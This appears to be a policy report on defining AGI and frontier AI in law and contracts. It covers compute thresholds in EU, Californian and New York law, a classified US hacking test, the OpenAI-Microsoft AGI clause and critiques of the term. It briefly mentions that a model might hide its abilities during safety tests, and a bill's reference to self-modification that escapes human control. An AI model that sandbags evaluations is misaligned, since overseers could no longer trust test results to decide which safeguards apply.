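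About 46% of the experts expected the ability to build frontier AI to stay with a few actors, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other organisations. Which group is right would greatly affect any treaty. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the companies that matter if the ability stays with a few actors, but would leave out many of the developers it needed to restrain if the ability spreads.

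A small version of the accident scenario may already have happened. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a security breach involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, led OpenAI to pause its model training. Sam Altman, who had long favoured rapid development, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

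Agreement between the United States and China also looks difficult. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, China has called the American companies' push for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes surveying experts in both countries about which risks they see and which remedies they consider most promising. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but suggests the survey could reveal unexpected common ground. The survey would also fill a gap, because the European study and the interviews reveal little about what Chinese experts want.

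### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

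The signatories asked for the ability to slow down if it becomes necessary. As The Decoder points out, they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Someone who opposes any slowdown today could therefore sign in good conscience.

In their personal comments on the statement, the signatories differ considerably. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, referred more cautiously to a "possible need" for coordination and wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, which commits him only to preparing for a slowdown.

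A statement's list of signatories names only people who agreed, so it can't show how common their view is. Suppose 10,000 employees could have signed this one. The 1,171 signatories would be about 12% of them, and the other 8,829 might include people who disagreed, agreed but worried about their careers, disliked one sentence or never saw the statement. Support could then be anywhere from about 12% to almost 100%. A survey that few people answer leaves similar uncertainty, but its organisers choose whom to invite and at least know how many people replied and how many said no.

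The number of names also depends on the date. There were 1,134 on the day of publication, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported over 1,200 a day later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) puts the total at more than 1,300 by September. It describes the signatories as computer scientists, although the statement identifies them only as employees. An open list can grow because more people hear about it, even if nobody's opinion changes.

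The list is still useful evidence of who supports the request. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. International controls would need these companies' cooperation, so their leaders' support makes them more feasible. Their support doesn't show the controls would be wise, and companies already at the frontier could benefit from rules that hold back their challengers.

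Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, went further in September and called for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported him. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses game theory to examine whether profit-seeking companies could slow down without government intervention. In its model, they sometimes can, because each company knows that if it breaks away, the others may start racing too, leaving them all worse off. This works only if companies can tell when a rival has broken away, which is another reason for reporting on internal research.

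Some insiders have lost patience with this approach. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Campaigners have made broader claims. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) uses the phrase "experts agree" about the dangers of AI that can build itself. A statement by leading figures cannot establish that experts agree, and even among the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, most of whom took the risk seriously, 16 mentioned technical obstacles that made them sceptical of explosive growth.

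A survey of researchers could in principle settle how common these opinions are. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This figure combines two very different policies, and it should not be taken to represent the whole field without details of the survey's sample, response rate and wording.

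### What would trigger government action?

Experts have named several developments that should lead governments or companies to act, or that they expect to have this effect.

| Trigger | Where experts name it | What someone would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | The interviews by Field and colleagues; *Pacing the Frontier* | How much of the research AI does, or how much faster it makes progress |
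| Dangerous capabilities | The 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues | Whether a model can do specific harmful things in tests |
| Scale | The European study by Ojanen and colleagues | How much computing power a developer has or uses |
| A serious accident | The survey by the Council on Foreign Relations | What harm occurred, and whether AI caused it |

None of these triggers requires a definition of AGI. A model could help someone make a weapon while failing at most office work, and a data centre's electricity use doesn't depend on whether its software is called AGI. Experts who disagree about whether AGI has arrived could still agree that one of these triggers has been met.

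*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban on superintelligence through a treaty that could postpone such systems for decades. It defines superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", which raises the same problems as definitions of AGI, including which humans and which tasks to use. By the paper's own account, the treaty would forgo some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry and give up America's technological lead.

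The treaty proposal cites a public statement from late 2025 that tens of thousands of people signed, including researchers and public figures. They called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Someone would have to judge when the ban applies and when scientists agree enough to lift it.

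Governing automated AI research requires a definition of that term, but not a definition of AGI. Suppose a developer's researchers spend 70% of their time writing code and running experiments, and 30% choosing which experiments to run. If an AI system does the coding and experiments almost instantly, projects take 30% as long, so research is about 3.3 times faster.

This system easily meets the definition that Field and colleagues gave their interviewees, because it contributes meaningfully to building frontier models. It fails a stricter definition they cite, which requires AI that can replace any remote research worker, because people still choose the experiments. It also falls short of the tenfold productivity increase that one interviewee suggested as a milestone. A government that wrote "automated AI research" into a treaty without specifying which of these it meant would leave the developer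 and its inspectors to argue about whether the treaty applied.

Even an exact measurement might not show how dangerous the system is. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that we do not yet have clear frameworks for thinking about what would happen if AI systems kept designing better successors. A 3.3-fold increase in speed might level off once the easy improvements run out, or it might help the developer automate the remaining 30%.

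Governments could require AI developers to report every few months how much of their research is done by AI and how much faster their projects have become. Regulators could decide later what level calls for intervention, but legislators would still have to specify which developers must report.

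## How do laws and contracts define advanced AI?

Most laws on advanced AI identify a model by the computing power used to train it. Laws in the European Union, California and New York set compute thresholds, and none of them depends on a definition of AGI. The US government uses a classified test of hacking ability instead. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft was the best-known one that depended on AGI, but it no longer does.

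### The European Union's two categories

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a broad category, the general-purpose AI model, and a narrower one within it. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market. It does not set a performance standard based on human ability.

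"Significant generality" is not much clearer than "general", so the European Commission added a rule of thumb in its July 2025 guidelines. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This is only an indication, and a model above the threshold that could only transcribe speech would still be too narrow. AlphaFold 3, which the *International AI Safety Report* counts as general-purpose AI, would probably fall outside the EU's category because it predicts molecular structures and does not generate language.

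The narrower category is the general-purpose AI model "with systemic risk". This category covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning that they match or exceed the most advanced models. Since that would be hard to establish for every new model, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but must supply the evidence.

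Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

The Commission can also put a model in the narrower category even if it falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use it. For example, the Commission could designate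 a model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, 40% below the threshold, if 12,000 European businesses use it and it can carry out long projects alone.

The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model, with its own duties, if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most companies that adapt a large model to their own documents use far less.

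These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in October 2026, compared with 10^26 in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

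Under a second test, a company is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Any frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases a frontier model, but only a large one must publish a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. That framework must cover models the company uses internally as well as those it sells.

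Revenue indicates whether a company can afford the paperwork, but it has little to do with how dangerous the company's model is. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and not have to publish a safety framework. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the law.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists which companies the policy should cover among the choices California still faces as it puts the law into practice. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

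New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a different second test, which covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. The Act also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's output, if the larger model was a frontier model and the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law and replaced the spending test with $500 million in revenue. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Ziosi's report, SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

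The 10^26 figure predates both state laws. In *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), President Biden required developers to report on models above that level. The order set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because even a fairly small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither state copied the biological threshold.

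### The same model under each law

Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training data can estimate the operations used to train it:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes:

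6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is more than three times the European threshold and about a third of the Californian one. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to train the same model on nearly 42 trillion tokens.

| Rule | What decides whether it covers a model | Does it cover the example? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose AI model | Generality, with 10^23 FLOP as an indication | Yes, if it generates text | In force |
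| EU, systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, unless the developer proves otherwise | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue for the main duties | No | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US voluntary framework | A classified test of hacking ability | Outsiders cannot tell | Unpublished |

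A large model doesn't always take a lot of computation to train, because many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. A model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token would need 4.5 × 10^24 operations for the same 15 trillion tokens, which is below even the European threshold.

### Why lawmakers use computing power

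Lawmakers count the arithmetic operations used to train a model as a proxy for its capabilities, because models trained with more operations have usually been more capable. They also use this count because companies can estimate it, and inspectors can check it, without testing the model. High thresholds also exempt universities and small companies, which can't afford that much computing power.

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between computing power and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to work well.

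First, developers learn to get the same performance from less computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that once required 10^26 operations would require only 10^25 after a little over two years. A model could then have all the abilities that worried California's lawmakers while using a tenth of the computing power in their definition.

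Second, more time to reason or better tools can make a model more capable after training. A threshold based on training classifies GPT-6 Astra the same way at every setting, even though its ARC-AGI-3 scores varied widely.

The third problem is distillation. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 1 trillion tokens of worked solutions. That takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, at two per parameter for each token. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on those solutions and other text, 10 trillion tokens in all, takes another 1.2 × 10^24. The EU's Act counts the computing power spent on generating training data, but the total is still only 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the Act's threshold. Yet the small model may have picked up many of the large one's skills. New York's original wording would have handled distillation better, provided that the large model was itself a frontier model and the distillation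 cost enough.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. When negotiators agreed on the EU's figure in December 2023, very few models exceeded it. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 that did. As chips improve, the threshold will cover more models that are no longer close to the frontier.

Defenders accept most of these points. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommend using computing power only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests and other evidence would then determine which safeguards a model needs. On this view, including a harmless model by mistake is tolerable because its developer would have to do only some testing and paperwork.

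That reply is more convincing for the EU's law than for California's. In the EU, a developer can try to show that a model above the threshold is not a systemic risk, and the Commission can add a dangerous model that falls below it. California has no way to add a model the filter missed, so a small but dangerous model stays outside the law until the legislature changes the definition. The reply is also less convincing for distilled models in general, because a filter is supposed to catch the models that need testing, and it can miss these.

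### Thresholds based on what a model can do

An alternative is to define a model by its abilities. Developers do this in safety frameworks that tie safeguards to capability thresholds, which describe dangerous things a model might be able to do. For example, OpenAI's 2025 framework has a threshold for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.

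This definition is much closer to what people worry about, and it doesn't become outdated when training gets cheaper. But it requires a test and someone to judge the result. Suppose a company asks 80 novices to plan the production of a harmless substitute for a pathogen, and half of them have the model's help. Nine people with the model produce a workable plan, compared with four without it. That difference could easily be due to chance. Even if it were not, someone would have to decide whether five extra successes among 40 people amount to "meaningful" help.

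Stelling and colleagues reviewed 12 frameworks and found that every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. They recommend pairing each threshold with a required level of safeguards, so that a company whose test results reach the threshold must either meet that level or pause. They also recommend a safety margin because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and they warn that a model might hide its abilities during a test.

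Laws have begun to rely on these frameworks. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a framework that meets certain criteria. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. It is unclear what counts as a violation, though, and it would be hard to prove that a company broke a promise merely to "consider" a pause. The compute threshold determines which companies need a framework, but each company largely chooses the capability thresholds in its own.

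### The secret American threshold

In 2023, several companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits the commitments about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier include GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" meant July 2023, almost every major model since then would qualify, but if it moved with the technology, a company could release the world's second-best model without being covered.

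The present framework comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order instructs agencies to develop a classified way to test how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how good a model has to be at these operations to count as a "covered frontier model".

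The framework is voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies, and can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise a licensing requirement.

This is a capability threshold, and a government agency, not the developer, decides whether a model meets it. But it covers only one kind of danger, so a model that excelled at designing pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Outsiders cannot check anything else because the details are secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported in August that the government had finished the framework but had not published it, named the models it was likely to cover, or said when testing would begin. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI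 models remains hidden as concerns* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details.

Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the test itself secret, because developers could train a model to do badly on questions they had seen. They have a weaker case for hiding the general rules, because a company can't plan around a threshold it doesn't know, and the public can't tell whether officials apply a secret threshold consistently.

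One publicly known exemption from the framework reportedly covers American open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Two models could therefore be equally good at hacking and only the closed one would face review. That is odd for a security test, because a company can restrict access to a closed model after release but can't recall one that people have downloaded. The EU, by contrast, doesn't extend its open-source exemption to systemic-risk models.

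Officials have also acted without waiting for the framework. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, with officials approving individual customers. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to explain its criteria. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. If she is right, the opinion of a few officials matters more to a developer than whatever formal definition of a covered model is eventually adopted.

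### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

Federal agencies now use "Super Intelligence" as an official term for AI of any kind. The White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on 29 September, directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

"Super Intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "AI", the term it replaces. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order uses the definition of AI in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. This is essentially the broad OECD definition that Krafft and colleagues recommend to lawmakers. It covers licence plate readers, so the term "Super Intelligence" in federal documents now includes them.

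*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order does not change statutes or apply to existing rules, contracts and grants. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until the end of November, to draft a definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the one in the statute. California's governor responded to the order by telling state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

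Six companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the order. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" refers to AI broadly in the accord, as it does in the order. Someone who knew only the usual meaning could think that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had made a deal about machines far more intelligent than people.

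The double meaning could cause trouble if Congress legislates on superintelligence in the usual sense. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called in December for a ban on it, and that Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to use the term only for models near or above "the high bar of super intelligence". A ban that relied on the executive branch's current definition would cover spam filters, so the law would have to define the term carefully.

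### Bills that define AGI or superintelligence

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill defines "advanced" AI systems as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would require their developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme, which would also look for signs of "artificial superintelligence".

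Under the bill, an AI system counts as superintelligence only if it has three characteristics or could easily be modified to have them: it can work autonomously for long periods toward broad objectives, it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across "most domains or tasks", and it may be able to change itself in ways that could let it escape human control.

Most experts would regard the second characteristic as a description of AGI, because the system only has to match people at most things. Like many definitions of AGI, it leaves open which people, which tasks and how many count as "most". The third characteristic is about risk and is hard to disprove, because a system only needs the *potential* to modify itself in ways that could *plausibly* defeat control. The bill's compute threshold is much easier to apply, and in practice it determines who has to submit a model for testing.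 Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official advisory body, proposed to Congress a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It defined AGI as at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains, but the same sentence said that AGI would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different standards, and a system that equalled the best people would meet only the first. If Congress had funded such a programme with a prize for success, the contractors and the government could have argued about which standard applied.

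A statute can mention AGI without this problem if little depends on the exact meaning. The defence authorisation act for 2026 instructed the Pentagon to set up a committee on future AI, including technologies that could lead to AGI. The committee's members can disagree about the definition and still write a useful report.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The parties to a contract can define a term however they like, but OpenAI and Microsoft found AGI difficult to define in their deal. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI wanted to ensure that no investor would own AGI. Microsoft's licence and other commercial rights therefore covered only technology that came before AGI, and the board of OpenAI's non-profit would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, using the definition in the company's charter.

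OpenAI could thus declare AGI and stood to gain from doing so. That may not have seemed important in 2019, when AGI looked remote and OpenAI had little revenue. By 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft both had far more to lose, and they added another test. The Information reported in December 2024 that the test was whether OpenAI had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. According to Wired, Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had met it.

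A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it is weak evidence of generality, since a product like the iPhone can be very profitable without being general. If the test depended on profits that a system *could* generate, the companies would also have to agree on a forecast. Neither company could settle the matter alone, which was an advantage.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also reduced what depended on it:

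- Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft could pursue AGI on its own. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds.

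The panel settled who decides, at least in principle, but the companies' announcement did not name the experts or give the criteria they would use. A great deal of money could have depended on those criteria. Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue owes its partner 20% of it until AGI arrives. One expert considers Expert AGI sufficient, while another requires full marks in all ten of the psychological domains. If those two milestones are three years apart, $30 billion in payments depends on which expert prevails. Each side would have had good reason to hire its own computer scientists and challenge the verdict in court.

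The companies never used the panel. They changed the deal again in April 2026 and removed the AGI clause, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI (2026) describes the new terms without mentioning AGI. Under these terms, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI will share revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

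Dates and a cap are much easier to enforce than a definition of AGI. Because the deal now uses them instead, Greg Brockman could welcome the "AGI era" in September without affecting what either company owed the other. But the deal no longer serves the clause's original purpose, since Microsoft will have a licence to use any AGI that OpenAI develops before 2032.

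## Should laws and policies use the term AGI?

A government can reasonably use the term AGI to describe what it hopes for, fears or wants studied. The term is a poor way to decide which companies a rule covers or when a duty begins, because companies with money at stake could dispute its meaning for years. Some critics want to drop the term altogether, but only part of their case applies to law, since much of it is about research goals and economics.

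### What a legal definition has to do

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, derived six requirements for legal definitions from EU and American law.

| Requirement | What it means | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | The definition leaves out cases that need no regulation | Proportionality |
| Not under-inclusive | It includes the cases that do need regulation | Effectiveness |
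| Precise | Anyone can tell clearly whether a case falls under it | Legal certainty; the American vagueness doctrine |
| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can, in principle, apply it | Legal certainty; the American vagueness doctrine |
| Practicable | People can apply it with little effort, using information they normally have | Good legislative practice |
| Flexible | It still works after the technology changes | Good legislative practice |

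Courts can strike down a law for violating proportionality or legal certainty, whereas practicability and flexibility are only good practice. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a law is too vague if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. A company that could be fined should therefore be able to work out beforehand whether the law covers its model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) adds that every part of a definition should refer to something officials can observe or find in documents. It also recommends examples and explicit exceptions for borderline cases.

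These requirements conflict. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition of "frontier model" would burden fairly harmless models, but a narrow one would miss dangerous ones. A compute threshold, for example, is more precise than "the most advanced models" but less flexible.

Schuett first applied his requirements to the term "artificial intelligence" and concluded that no existing definition met the most important ones. Most definitions covered game-playing programs that need no regulation, and some left out dangerous systems. For example, if AI means systems that achieve their goals, a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians doesn't count. He advised lawmakers to define the sources of risk instead, by combining how a system works, what people use it for and what it can do.

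One objection is that courts handle vague words all the time. Schuett replies that vagueness is a matter of degree, and that leaving the definition to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. His reply is even stronger for AGI, because the term has no settled ordinary meaning and judges have no cases on it, unlike the centuries of cases they can use to interpret "reasonable care".

Schuett doubted that generality, AGI's distinctive feature, could be defined precisely enough for a law. He suggested instead defining abilities that could lead to AGI, such as recursive self-improvement, which he described as an agent's ability to "iteratively improve its own performance". That description is still too broad, because it would cover a chess program that gets better by playing against itself. A usable definition would have to specify what the system improves, by how much and with how little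 human help.

A law could use the term "AGI" and define it as any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That would be enforceable, but the term would have no legal effect of its own and would mislead anyone who didn't read the definition. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the White House's "Super Intelligence" order similarly changed a label without changing the legal definition.

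### Checking a definition of AGI

Aguilera Briones offers a procedure for deciding whether a definition of AGI is fit to be a public standard. The Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI), published in June 2026, has five criteria, and an evaluator rates the definition high, partial or low on each:

- **Testability:** whether independent evaluators could run a test and agree on the result.
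- **Generality:** whether the definition requires breadth, either across areas fixed in advance or on tasks for which nobody prepared the system.
- **Autonomy:** whether it says if the system must act on its own or if answering prompts is enough.
- **Comparison:** whether it specifies the standard to beat, including which people and at what.
- **Stability:** whether old results still make sense after a revision, and whether revisions apply only to later tests.

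There is no total score, because a total would hide the differences the procedure is meant to expose. The evaluator then carries out an unscored audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who can revise the definition.

DAF-AGI's criteria cover who controls a definition, which Schuett's requirements do not. But unlike Schuett's requirements, they don't cover whether the systems that meet a definition are the ones that need regulating, so a definition could rate high on all five criteria and still be useless in a safety law.

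The table applies the procedure to two definitions, using Aguilera Briones's own ratings.

| Question | OpenAI's charter | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Is it testable? | Partial: measurable in principle, but it doesn't say which occupations count | High: it adapts standard psychological tests |
| Does it require breadth? | Partial: someone must choose the occupations later | High: it fixes ten domains in advance |
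| Is it clear about autonomy? | Partial: it says "highly autonomous" but gives nothing to check | Partial: it doesn't say whether answering prompts is enough |
| Is the comparison specific? | Partial: human workers, with no percentile, cost or quality | High: a well-educated adult |
| Is it stable? | Partial: no rule for updating the occupations | Partial: the tests and weights can change |
| Who wrote it? | OpenAI | A large group from many institutions |
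| Who gains from the verdict? | OpenAI, which could profit from declaring AGI or from denying it | The authors, in reputation; no documented financial interest |
| Who certifies it? | Nobody named | The authors, with their own tests |
| Can outsiders verify or appeal? | No | Not yet |
| Who can revise it? | OpenAI, internally | The authors control the test but not the underlying theory |

A regulator that adopted the charter's definition would still have to list the occupations, set the pass mark and appoint someone to judge whether a system meets it. If the regulator used the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, it would have less to write, but it would need to specify a set of tests and hire independent graders.

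Two of the high ratings seem generous. Under DAF-AGI's rules, a definition rates "high" on testability only if others could reproduce its results, but Hendrycks and colleagues let graders choose the tests and expect the graders' totals to differ. "A well-educated adult" is also less specific than it sounds, because many graduates would not get full marks. If both ratings dropped to partial, this definition would rate higher than the charter's only on breadth.

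Such disagreement is unsurprising because Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, and nobody has yet tested whether other evaluators would give the same ratings.

### How one claim of AGI got several verdicts

Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones found that only performance-based definitions supported the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks. These definitions supported it only if the chosen tasks were broad enough.

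The psychological definition also compares AI systems with a well-educated adult, but it requires them to match that person in every domain. The models of 2025 did not meet it because they had severe gaps in long-term memory. Under DeepMind's levels, the systems of the time were classed as Emerging AGI. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that tests learning efficiency, the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%. The economic definitions did not establish whether existing systems qualified as AGI.

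The argument therefore sounds more demanding than it is, just as a student who picks which exams count could claim to have beaten the best pupil in the school. Aguilera Briones concludes that nobody can settle the claim until its supporters say which tasks count and who judges the result, not that the claim is false. The AGI Society noted that the executives who announced AGI in September 2026 didn't even specify a definition.

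Some of the evidence is out of date. Four teams have since passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, so an evaluator who repeated the exercise today might reach a different verdict on learning efficiency. But the definitions would still measure different things and could give conflicting results for any system with uneven abilities.

The ratings also apply only to settling public disputes over whether a system is AGI. Aguilera Briones notes that other purposes would call for different priorities. People who only need a shared vocabulary can accept a vague definition, and those who want early warning of danger can accept one that produces false alarms.

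The audit matters most for countries that import their definitions. The 19 countries in a Latin American AI index receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI, although they produce about 6.6% of the world's output, and they have little say in international standards. OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate their AGI clause when it stopped suiting them, but a country that had copied the same definition into its law would have had no part in the renegotiation. Aguilera Briones proposes that governments keep enough expertise to examine an imported definition, challenge it and refuse revisions, not that each country write its own. The paper discloses that this recommendation would benefit its author's wider research programme.

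### Does the word mislead people?

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 other researchers made the fullest case against AGI as a goal in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*. They start by observing that people disagree about what the term means, partly over values such as which abilities matter and what kind of future to build, but use it as if they agreed. This hides the disagreement, so people never properly debate it.

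"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" uses the term "generality debt" for what builds up when a research team promises generality without saying which kind. "General" can mean, among other things, that a system does many kinds of task, copes with data it has never seen or accepts many kinds of input. Like programmers who take shortcuts they have to fix later, the team puts off a decision that will be harder to make later. If a legislature passed an AGI law without choosing a meaning, the courts would have to choose one.

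Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend specific goals, a variety of goals, and a wider range of people to set them. The first recommendation applies directly to law, but the call for variety applies less well because researchers can pursue many goals at once, while a rule has to set one boundary that everyone can identify.

They also consider the reply that a better definition would solve the problem. They credit Morris and colleagues with separating some disputes that other definitions conflate, and admit that they can't rule out a definition that avoids the traps. But they think the term has acquired a cultural meaning that no definition can control, which lets people attach utopian or catastrophic expectations to it. An experiment could test this by giving legislators the same bill and definition, with "AGI" in half the copies and a neutral label in the rest, then asking which systems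 the bill covers.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes a more limited objection. She thinks AGI was a useful term in the early 2000s, when every system was narrow and people only needed a name for something much more capable. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away but has no clear edge up close. AI's abilities are so uneven that today's systems meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. If AI had improved evenly, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

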